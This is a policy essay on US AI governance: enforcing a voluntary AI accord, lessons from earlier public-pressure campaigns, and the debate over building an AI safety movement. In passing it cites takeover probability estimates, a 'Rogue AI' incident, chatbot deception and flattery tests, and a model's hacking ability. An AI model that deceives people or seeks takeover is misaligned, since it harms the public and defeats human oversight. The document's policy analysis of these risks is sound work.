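On December 3 the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates. The companies agreed to do three things by December 31, 2026: form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the same date they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

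The dates make it easier to check whether companies follow the accord, for example by having an auditor on January 1. They also strengthen an argument by Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that the agency might act against companies that break their promises. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and Mehta said a company may be deceiving the public if it publicly commits to something and then fails to do it. He knew of no other main way to enforce the accord.

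Regulators have enforced company promises before, but slowly. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users. The company then violated the settlement, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC's power to penalize Facebook came mostly from the settlement, which turned loose promises into specific legal duties. An AI company could likewise break a promise, sign a settlement and face a heavy fine only after violating that settlement, so this process would offer little protection if the first broken promise led to a catastrophe.

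The FTC would also have to prove that a statement was misleading and that it mattered to consumers. Investigators can test the claim "we have hired an auditor," but "our controls are robust" is much harder to disprove. Senator Richard Blumenthal identified a simpler way out of a pledge, since a company can stop being "morally bound" whenever it likes (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). If the company announces this before changing its conduct, it may not have deceived anyone.

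Enforcement also depends on the agency's priorities. In its 2025 AI plan, the administration told the FTC to review past investigations and orders that might unduly burden innovation. Under this policy, the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. A broken pledge is closer to a false statement than to a problem with what a product can do. Still, the FTC would be punishing companies for breaking an agreement that the president has called only "morally binding."

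### Whether weak first steps become binding

Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start," and its text leaves open the possibility that the steps might one day become law. OpenAI had argued similarly in June, describing earlier voluntary commitments as building blocks for a federal framework. The best test of this argument is what happened to those commitments.

In July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. More companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies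 on public evidence of compliance. The average score was 53% overall but 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. A company may keep good security measures secret, so a zero does not prove that it broke its promise, but it does mean that outsiders could not confirm the promise was kept.

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges, told Sanger that the administration knew they would not be enough, so it followed them with a binding executive order that October. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute that Biden's administration had created to test models survived under a new name, but Sanger called it a bit player.

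Congress did not fill the gap. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it, AP noted. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers could share advanced models with the government before release, but this too was voluntary. The White House said it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would be government overreach, Fortune (2026) reported. Three years after the first pledges, the largest companies signed a similar one, which the former investment official found less detailed than Biden's.

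California and New York did more, making some voluntary safety practices compulsory through SB 53 and the RAISE Act. These laws are the best evidence for the argument that voluntary pledges are a first step toward binding rules, but nobody can tell whether the 2023 pledges helped bring them about or whether legislators would have passed them anyway. New York City's Local Law 144 is evidence against that argument, since the city weakened it between the first draft and the final rules.

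A government can also make a voluntary program binding without passing a law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic was an implicit threat to other developers, and that OpenAI had this threat in mind when it agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6. If that is right, the companies may have more reason to honor the accord than its text suggests. But such pressure depends on whom the White House favors, and no written rule sets out what companies must do.

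A new Congress will follow the new accord in January, with Democrats holding 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, already supports mandatory testing before release. The companies' minimum standards are also due in January. If the companies publish them, a legislator could copy them into a bill and add penalties. The companies would then find it awkward to call their own standards unworkable.

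## Cases where public pressure helped

Studying only failed policies cannot show why they failed. If nine out of ten failed AI laws had vague definitions, but so did nine out of ten successful ones, vagueness would not explain the failures. Public pressure had better or mixed results in a Senate vote on state AI laws, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops, and city bans on police facial recognition.

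### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. A later version instead limited certain federal subsidies to states that held back on AI rules. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee, in *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, put the broadband money at stake at $42 billion. The measure was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). On July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

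The opponents, who had little else in common, included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. More than 260 legislators from all 50 states signed a letter warning about deepfake scams and algorithmic discrimination, StateScoop reported. Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI, wrote to Congress along with other bereaved parents.

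These groups could agree on removing the moratorium because each had a state law or power to protect. Governors kept their authority, and Tennessee's musicians kept the ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of their voices. It was harder for them to agree on a law to replace it, which fits the common claim that public opinion blocks policies more easily than it creates them.

The margin makes the result look more certain than it was. Senator Ted Cruz and Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and musicians' voices. Blackburn then backed out and sponsored the amendment to remove the whole provision. Cruz said the compromise would otherwise have "passed easily" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). After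 it collapsed, even Cruz voted for removal. The one senator who voted to keep the moratorium, Thom Tillis, opposed the entire budget bill.

Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, credits popular opposition, which reached senators through Blackburn and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Leicht argues that this opposition persuaded senators because it seemed genuinely grassroots, and that the protest group PauseAI contributed little. More than 70% of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted both state and federal regulators involved, according to *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). But public pressure was only one of several causes, since governors would probably have objected to losing power even if no voter had cared about AI.

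The vote protected states' ability to make AI laws, which is valuable only if the laws are good. California and New York both enacted frontier safety laws later in 2025, and under the final version of the moratorium they would have risked losing federal money by enforcing them. States can also pass bad laws, such as California's deepfake rules. But the moratorium contained no federal safety standard, so Congress did not give one up by removing it.

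### Preemption after the vote

Supporters of preemption failed a second time to attach it to an unrelated bill, PYMNTS reported in *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. In December 2025, Trump revived part of the idea in an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, much like the condition that 99 senators had just removed.

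An executive order can make a state law expensive to defend, even though it can't repeal it. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. In May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that dropped many of the original law's safety and testing requirements, according to the privacy group EPIC. Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive.

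The administration also tried to satisfy parts of the coalition that had defeated the moratorium. Its order said any proposed federal law should leave state child safety laws alone. In March 2026 it sent Congress a framework that covered children, electricity costs and intellectual property. Neil Chilson, the former FTC technologist, called this an attempt "to build a larger tent," according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

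Congress has not yet passed a preemption law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override of state laws on how companies build AI models. States would have remained free to regulate how people use AI, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Their separate FRONTIER Act would set federal safety rules for the largest models and bar states from imposing new duties in the same areas. After the November election, Trahan proposed changing that bill so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Obernolte has not yet agreed to the change.

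Companies have a reasonable complaint about differing state rules. At a December panel, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA cited laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that even a three-year override would stop states from responding to new risks. Trahan's change would keep the strongest protections but leave companies with some of the variation Schruers described.

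### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. They said a 10% loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 more skin cancers a year in the United States, and called for a boycott and ban of CFC sprays. Oregon, Berkeley and Ann Arbor adopted bans. In June 1975 the household products company SC Johnson announced that it had removed CFCs from its production lines, according to the company's *CFCs out of aerosol*.

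Competitors followed and advertised their sprays as safe for the ozone layer, as Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) describe in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. Fluorocarbon releases from American spray cans fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). That 41% drop came before the federal ban on most fluorocarbon sprays took effect, though some companies were probably already preparing for it.

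Shoppers could easily join the boycott of CFC aerosol sprays because pump sprays and other propellants did the same job. The alternatives were also so much cheaper that Mexico's spray industry led its own switch away from CFCs. Regulators exempted a few uses without good substitutes, such as some inhalers.

The spray can ban did not solve the problem, because it left out refrigerators, foam and industrial solvents, and most of Europe kept using CFC sprays. By the mid-1980s, world CFC production was back near its 1974 peak. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. In 1986, 79 environmental groups called for a complete phaseout within ten years, and schoolchildren confronted McDonald's over its foam packaging.

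In 1987 an international team of experts estimated that producing substitutes for the remaining uses would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. The extra cost was about $2.60 to $7 a kilogram, and a household refrigerator contained less than a kilogram. Redesigning the products also cost money, but the gas itself added little to their price.

That September, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. Its first targets were modest, requiring members to halve production of certain CFCs by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). But it was stronger than a pledge because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which limited displacement, and because members could tighten it as evidence and substitutes improved. From 1990, a fund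 helped developing countries pay for the change.

Andersen and colleagues helped carry out the phaseout, so they have reason to think well of it, but independent measurements also show that it worked. Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Ozone layer recovery is on track, helping avoid global warming by 0.5°C*. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. Outside the Antarctic, though, evidence that recovery has begun is still limited, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

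The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of the treaty's effect. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because of unusual winds. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were at their peak level of 2000, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). At 10.5 million square miles, the hole was about 9 to 16% smaller than it could have been. This comparison understates the treaty's effect, because without the treaty the chemicals would have kept accumulating after 2000.

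Consumer pressure deserves much of the credit for the early American switch away from CFCs in spray cans, but less for the Montreal Protocol. The treaty also depended on the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and on companies that saw a market in substitutes. Some of the substitutes adopted under the treaty were powerful greenhouse gases, and members had to amend it in 2016 to reduce their use.

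### Genetically modified crops

European protesters against genetically modified (GM) crops got most of what they wanted, but scientific evidence suggests that much of what they won was a mistake. The essay *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws lessons from their campaign about stopping AI development. Its author, who had taken part in several AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours studying the history of the GM protests and surveyed six historians.

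GM crops reached Europe in March 1996, the same month the mad cow disease crisis broke out. Dolly the cloned sheep made the news the following February. Neither event had anything to do with the safety of GM food, but news coverage of GM food grew and became more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Campaigners persuaded supermarkets to drop GM ingredients, and several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999, five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which began an unofficial moratorium. By 2018, farmers were growing GM crops on only about 0.1 million hectares in Europe, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

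The essay argues that small protests can attract a lot of coverage, that anger at an injustice moves people more than estimates of risk, and that campaigners need allies in government. It considered an American AI pause unlikely in the near term, mainly because such allies were missing. Dozens of candidates have since won seats in Congress after campaigning for a data center halt, which weakens that objection. But the essay also cited the AI industry's modest lobbying as encouraging, and that lobbying has since grown enormously. The essay also acknowledges that European countries could restrict GM crops without a treaty or fear of losing an arms race. It deliberately leaves aside whether an AI pause would be good policy.

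Scientists have reached clearer judgments about GM crops than about advanced AI. In 2010, after funding more than 130 research projects, the European Commission concluded that GM crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones.

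The restrictions had drawbacks. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%. Europe would probably have gained less, because the benefits were largest in developing countries. In 2022 Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim estimated that if Europe had grown GM crops as widely as the United States, greenhouse gas emissions would have fallen by an amount equal to 7.5% of those from European farming. Most of that reduction depends on the assumption that higher European yields would lead farmers elsewhere to clear less land.

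Protesters also made it harder to test their claims. They destroyed experimental fields, and extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Some of those trials could have tested fears about the environment, which had more support than the fears about food. British government experiments published in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects in fields of GM beet and spring rapeseed than in conventional fields, because of the weedkillers used with the GM crops. They found the opposite for maize.

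That evidence supports rules for particular crops and weedkillers rather than a halt to nearly all GM crops. Many protesters also wanted to choose what they ate, which labels address, or to limit the power of seed companies, which competition law addresses. The campaign was very successful at keeping GM crops out of Europe, but it was misguided as protection for human health. Like Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors, it shows that winning a policy doesn't always reduce harm.

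### Police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a picture, often from a security camera, with a database of photos and returns possible matches. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after the software wrongly matched him with a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. By January 2025 the Washington Post had found at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. There may have been more, since police often do not disclose that they used the software.

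In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested 189 facial recognition algorithms. Many wrongly matched photos of Black and Asian people 10 to 100 times as often as photos of white people, although the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences.

San Francisco banned facial recognition in May 2019, after civil liberties groups had campaigned for a ban. Their evidence included a 2018 test in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* credits anger over Williams's arrest with forcing cities like San Francisco to ban the technology, but the arrest came eight months after San Francisco's ban. The arrest may have helped later bans, such as Portland, Oregon's in September 2020.

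The bans stopped city police from openly running their own systems, but some officers got around them by having other agencies run searches. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco police had requested at least five such searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. Austin police had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighboring department, some of which appeared to produce matches. San Francisco's police department admitted that its officers' requests broke the city's rules, but the city did not penalize it. These requests are harder to detect than software purchases because someone has to inspect officers' emails to find them.

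Some places reversed their bans on police use of facial recognition. New Orleans banned it in 2020 but, as violent crime rose, let police use it again in 2022 to investigate violent crimes. Virginia barred most local police from using it in 2021 and replaced the ban with rules a year later. The reversal in New Orleans brought little benefit at first. Politico examined police records from October 2022 to August 2023 and found that most searches failed to identify a suspect. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that a private camera network had been sending New Orleans police live alerts about wanted people, which the new rules did not allow.

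Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests the bans on police use of facial recognition prevented, or how many crimes went unsolved because of them. A narrower rule might prevent most of the wrongful arrests and still let police use the technology to solve some crimes. The Post found that police could have cleared most of the eight people wrongfully arrested with basic checks, such as verifying an alibi. In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by Williams and agreed to stop arresting people based on a facial recognition match alone. This rule targets the cause of the wrongful arrests more precisely than a ban does, but it does not help people who object to being identified whenever they walk past a camera. A ban is better for them if the city enforces it.

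### Conditions for success

| Case | Demand | Substitutes | Drafted remedy | Who enforces it | Measurable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote | Clear: remove one provision | None needed | An amendment | Nobody needs to | No federal preemption law after 17 months |
| Ozone | Clear: stop making CFCs | Cheap for sprays, dearer for other uses | A treaty with targets | Governments, with trade limits | Nearly 99% of banned substances phased out |
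| GM crops | Clear: keep them out | Conventional crops | Bans and refused approvals | National governments | About 0.1 million hectares in 2018 |
| Facial recognition | Clear: stop police use | Ordinary detective work, for some cases | City laws | Mostly the cities themselves | At least 18 searches despite bans, and no count of arrests prevented |

The GM restrictions meet these conditions about as well as the ozone treaty does, so the conditions help explain whether a measure takes effect, but not whether it is worth having. The treaty was the better policy because CFCs were destroying ozone, while the main health fear about GM food lacked good evidence. The facial recognition bans had a clear demand and a drafted remedy, and their main weakness was enforcement.

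Four cases can suggest explanations but not test them. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of those. The cases are also famous, and it is easy to call a demand clear after it has succeeded. Adding the local votes against data centers would enlarge the sample, but most of their effects are still unknown.

A better test would score many bills on these conditions before anyone knew the results, then check years later which ones had reduced the harm they targeted. There are enough bills to do this, since CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

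## The dispute over raising public attention

Public pressure can stop a bad measure, but people who want stronger rules for advanced AI disagree about whether to try to increase it. In September 2025 Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, urged them not to build a popular movement. A year later public attention rose sharply anyway, so some of each side's claims can now be checked.

### Leicht's case against a movement

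By a movement, Leicht means an organized group of voters who make AI safety more salient and press politicians to act. He argues as follows:

1. The most useful safety policies keep changing, because the technology does. A campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would be unworkable today.
2. Movements hold on to fixed demands. People join for a specific goal, and many see a change of goal as a betrayal.
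3. Nobody can see the risk of catastrophe fall. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because the number of deaths showed what still needed doing. AI campaigners have no such number.
4. Causes with broader appeal, such as jobs, the environment and anger at big companies, therefore take over the movement.
5. When it comes out that safety donors paid to organize the movement, officials dismiss genuine public support as astroturf, meaning a paid campaign made to look spontaneous.

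A movement that drifted from its aims or came under new control would be useless for safety, but the harm would come from its damage to existing support. Leicht argues that politicians court 5,000 activists because they see them as a sign that many other voters feel the same way, not for the activists' own votes. If a funder recruited the activists, they are much weaker evidence of wider support.

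In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht proposes keeping policies that need precision, such as rules for frontier models and international treaties, out of public view while specialists from industry and safety groups work out compromises. For issues that will become prominent anyway, he says advocates should prepare workable policies in advance, which he describes as finding "the best versions of bad ideas." For example, they could persuade politicians who worry about jobs to raise corporate income tax instead of taxing AI use. A child safety bill might require tests for deception and flattery in chatbots instead of age checks.

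Leicht still supports some public campaigning, but by narrow groups that each speak for one constituency. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. He also warns companies that if they refuse every compromise, their opponents will turn to the public and the companies will face worse rules later.

### Why others want more attention

*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, describes three ways in which hostility to AI could slow unsafe development:

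- It gives insiders permission to speak. Whistleblowers are more likely to come forward if they expect the public to support them.
- It puts pressure on companies to say they care about safety. The words may be hollow, but activists, investors and regulators can hold companies to them. ExxonMobil published climate risk reports in 2018, after years of resisting its investors.
- It creates political friction. Local bans and state investigations make companies more cautious, even if most of the individual measures fail.

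The essay concedes that stoking hostility can backfire, for example by leading companies to fake safety or hide their work, and its author does not know which messages would do more good than harm. It also agrees with Leicht that public opinion is better at stopping things than at creating them. They differ on what safety requires. Friction from any source helps if slowing AI down is enough, but it helps much less if safety depends on carefully designed rules.

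The head of the French think tank CeSIA argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (July 2026) that governments and companies already know of many useful measures but do not adopt them. For example, screening synthetic DNA orders makes it harder to build a dangerous virus and is fairly cheap, but the United States still does not require it. The essay cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world makes little effort and 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt later raised the 7% figure to 19%. These numbers are one forecaster's guesses. The essay's author, who runs an organization that does this kind of advocacy, admits to having a stake in the argument.

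The essay mainly proposes repeated, frank conversations with the 100 to 1,000 people who most influence AI policy. Leicht also wants officials to understand the risks, so the disagreement is mainly about how openly to discuss extinction and how much to involve everyone else.

One objection is that early laws may lock in mistakes. The essay replies that doing nothing is far more dangerous if the chance of a takeover is about 50%. This is a good answer if a flawed law would only waste money and keep useful products off the market, but it fails if the law makes a takeover more likely, for instance by encouraging companies to keep their strongest models in-house, where outsiders cannot examine them.

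Suppose good policy would halve the risk and bad policy would raise it by a tenth, and a campaign to raise public attention adds 5 percentage points to the chance of good policy and 30 to the chance of bad policy. If the risk starts at 50%, the campaign changes it by −0.05 × 25 + 0.30 × 5, an increase of 0.25 points. If the risk starts at 2%, the campaign still increases it, by 0.01 points. If the campaign instead added 10 points to the chance of good policy, it would reduce the risk in both cases. To decide whether a campaign would help, people therefore need to estimate how often public pressure leads to good policy and how often to bad, not just how large the danger is.

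Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are ordinary people) argues that years of closed-door work left a gap that lobbyists and populist politicians filled. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the organized groups that take part will shape the law. On this view, safety groups need people who care about jobs, surveillance and children, because few people will march over the risk of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also concludes that talking directly about extinction will not build the movement it advocates.

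Shakeel Hashim takes a middle position in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Hashim considers it optimistic, "if not naive," to expect quiet expert work to produce strong rules in the current political climate, so populism may be the only way to get catastrophic risk considered at all. But this approach requires a lasting coalition concerned with both catastrophic and everyday harms, and Hashim thinks its foundations look shaky.

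### Whether campaigners can change their demands

Leicht is right that some safety proposals become outdated, but both movements and governments can get stuck with them. One of his examples is a rule for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Officials and experts, not protesters, chose that same threshold for the European Union's AI Act. The act lets the European Commission update the number, which is a better remedy than avoiding public campaigns.

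Other demands, including outside audits, incident reports and DNA screening, have stayed useful for years. Leicht replies that such modest measures do not excite anyone enough to sustain a movement. PauseAI has kept to a bigger demand, a global treaty to pause frontier AI. The main doubt about the treaty is whether countries would sign it, not whether it is out of date.

His example of a movement that could not change its goal is weak. He notes that the UK Independence Party (UKIP) did badly after Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016. But its former leader, Nigel Farage, went on to lead Reform UK, whose campaign centered on immigration won 14% of the vote in the 2024 general election, more than UKIP ever had. Environmental groups trying to protect the ozone layer also changed their demands, from a boycott of spray cans to a complete phaseout of CFCs.

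The ozone campaigners could point to measurements of the ozone layer, though, which supports the strongest part of Leicht's argument, his claim about visible progress. The nearest equivalent for AI is a rating of companies' precautions. The CeSIA essay cites one by the nonprofit SaferAI, in which Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in the industry would score 59%. A movement could campaign for higher scores, but they measure only precautions, so they would not show that the remaining danger had fallen. Quiet negotiators cannot show that a compromise reduced the risk either.

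### Whether other causes take over

The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill gives some support to Leicht's fear of a takeover. When the two announced it, Sanders spoke at length about extinction. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" to describe immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs, according to Transformer. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir has also accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development."

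*contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply to another of Leicht's essays, argues that a movement against AI is forming whether or not he wants one, so safety advocates should join and steer it. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* makes the same case. In a comment on the reply, Leicht accepted that the movement will happen. He thinks safety advocates may have enough influence to make a pause popular but not enough to add the difficult parts, such as an international agreement.

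The evidence so far is mixed. According to the reply, Leicht expected a populist pause to lack export controls, but the bill includes them. The bill does lack a plan for a treaty, as he would have predicted. In September 2026, Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, a measure almost entirely about catastrophic risk. Local opponents of data centers still mostly object for other reasons, such as water and energy use.

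### Whether funding discredits real support

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. Within days, critics made the attack Leicht had predicted, calling the resignation part of a coordinated plot. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Safety groups quickly spread his statement.

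Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article, listed grants to some of those groups from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who had also led an early investment in Anthropic. The article admitted that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, answered that many of the critics had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X and found that nine lines of attack spiked after the resignation. But Johnston selected accounts that were promoting the attacks, so the analysis cannot show how much of the criticism came from industry. Some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry.

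Amuse's list included Encode, which Leicht used as a model of a safer kind of organization. Grants to small expert groups were enough for the critics to make their charge, even without a mass movement. Staying narrow and professional therefore protects a group less than Leicht hoped.

There is no sign that the attacks destroyed public support. Quinnipiac began its September poll 16 days after Coxon's resignation and still found overwhelming support for independent safety standards. Leicht's claim is mainly about officials, though, and is harder to test. The White House shared an attack on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much early AI safety funding, but this administration had opposed regulation long before Coxon resigned. Testing the claim would require finding legislators who had taken public concern seriously and stopped doing so when they learned who paid for the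 campaigns.

### What quiet lobbying has achieved

According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, expert lobbying helped produce President Biden's 2023 executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. The institute has lasted, but President Trump revoked the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

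California legislators passed a fairly moderate safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. He signed the lighter SB 53 a year later, and New York then enacted a weakened RAISE Act. Specialists and legislators developed both laws without a mass movement, and Encode helped shape California's. Quiet policy work therefore has a better record than protest at creating American rules for frontier models. Public opposition did more to protect those rules, by helping defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

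Companies have much more access to officials than safety groups do. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to the CeSIA essay. Leicht argues that safety advocates are not underdogs fighting big tobacco, because they have plenty of money and strong institutions in Washington. That may be true in Washington, but the Brussels figures suggest it is not true everywhere.

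Policy made out of public view can also be poorly targeted. In April 2026 the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, and they responded with an executive order that no popular movement had asked for. In ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis*, an August interview, Leicht himself said that the resulting system focused far too much on hacking. Early access to a model lets defenders fix their software, but it would not let anyone stockpile vaccines against every pathogen that a biology model might design.

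Campaigners can also speak openly about extinction without organizing crowds. The advocacy group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 backed its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation, according to *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026). In Canada, one ControlAI employee assembled a cross-party group of members of Parliament and prompted hearings, according to the CeSIA essay. These results are evidence against the fear that frank talk drives politicians away, though backing a campaign is much easier for a lawmaker than voting for a law that companies oppose.

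Forty members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026. The CeSIA essay gives a doubling time of about five and a half months for this number, but growth from "a handful" in early 2023 to forty is roughly one doubling a year.

### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

Leicht also fears that protesters will damage the reputation of expert groups. Social movement researchers call a movement's most confrontational groups its radical flank, and they have found that it can help moderates as well as hurt them.

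*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two experiments on animal rights and climate change with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group that used radical tactics, because the moderate group looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

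A study of real protests supports the same conclusion. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted a major motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protest, so something else may have caused the change.

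Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab, who worked on that study, described a similar case to Transformer. Insulate Britain, an unpopular group that blocked roads, declared that it had failed. But it drew attention to home insulation, and moderate groups then won policy changes.

Leicht replies to this research that moderates benefit only if people can tell them apart from the radicals. The experiments made that easy by describing the groups separately, but it is harder in AI safety, where the public knows few of the organizations and many share funders. Researchers could test his reply by telling half the participants that the radical and moderate groups have the same donor. Until someone does, the research gives AI groups a reason to keep their distance from radicals, but not to expect harm from every protest.

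### Which predictions came true

Coxon's post got more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Two researchers had already left AI companies with public warnings, one in 2024 and one in February 2026, but neither drew nearly as much attention. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that the pollster David Shor found AI gained as much salience in a week as in the previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

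Weeks before the surge, Leicht said in ChinaTalk that he would not be surprised if the midterms were fairly quiet on AI, but they were not. He also doubted that catastrophic risk would become a major political issue, because he saw few ways for people to get a clear warning short of a disaster. Much of the campaign was about data centers, so he may still be right that few people vote on catastrophic risk.

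The CeSIA essay predicted that political will would not rise quickly enough by itself, and that a shock would change policy only if advocates had prepared for it. Such a shock came two months later. Nate Soares, coauthor of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had struggled to get meetings in Congress, but after the resignation about six members came to a meeting he had planned with one. Zvi reports that another representative, Greg Casar, already took extinction seriously because he had read the book. This supports the case for preparation, but Casar is only one member of Congress.

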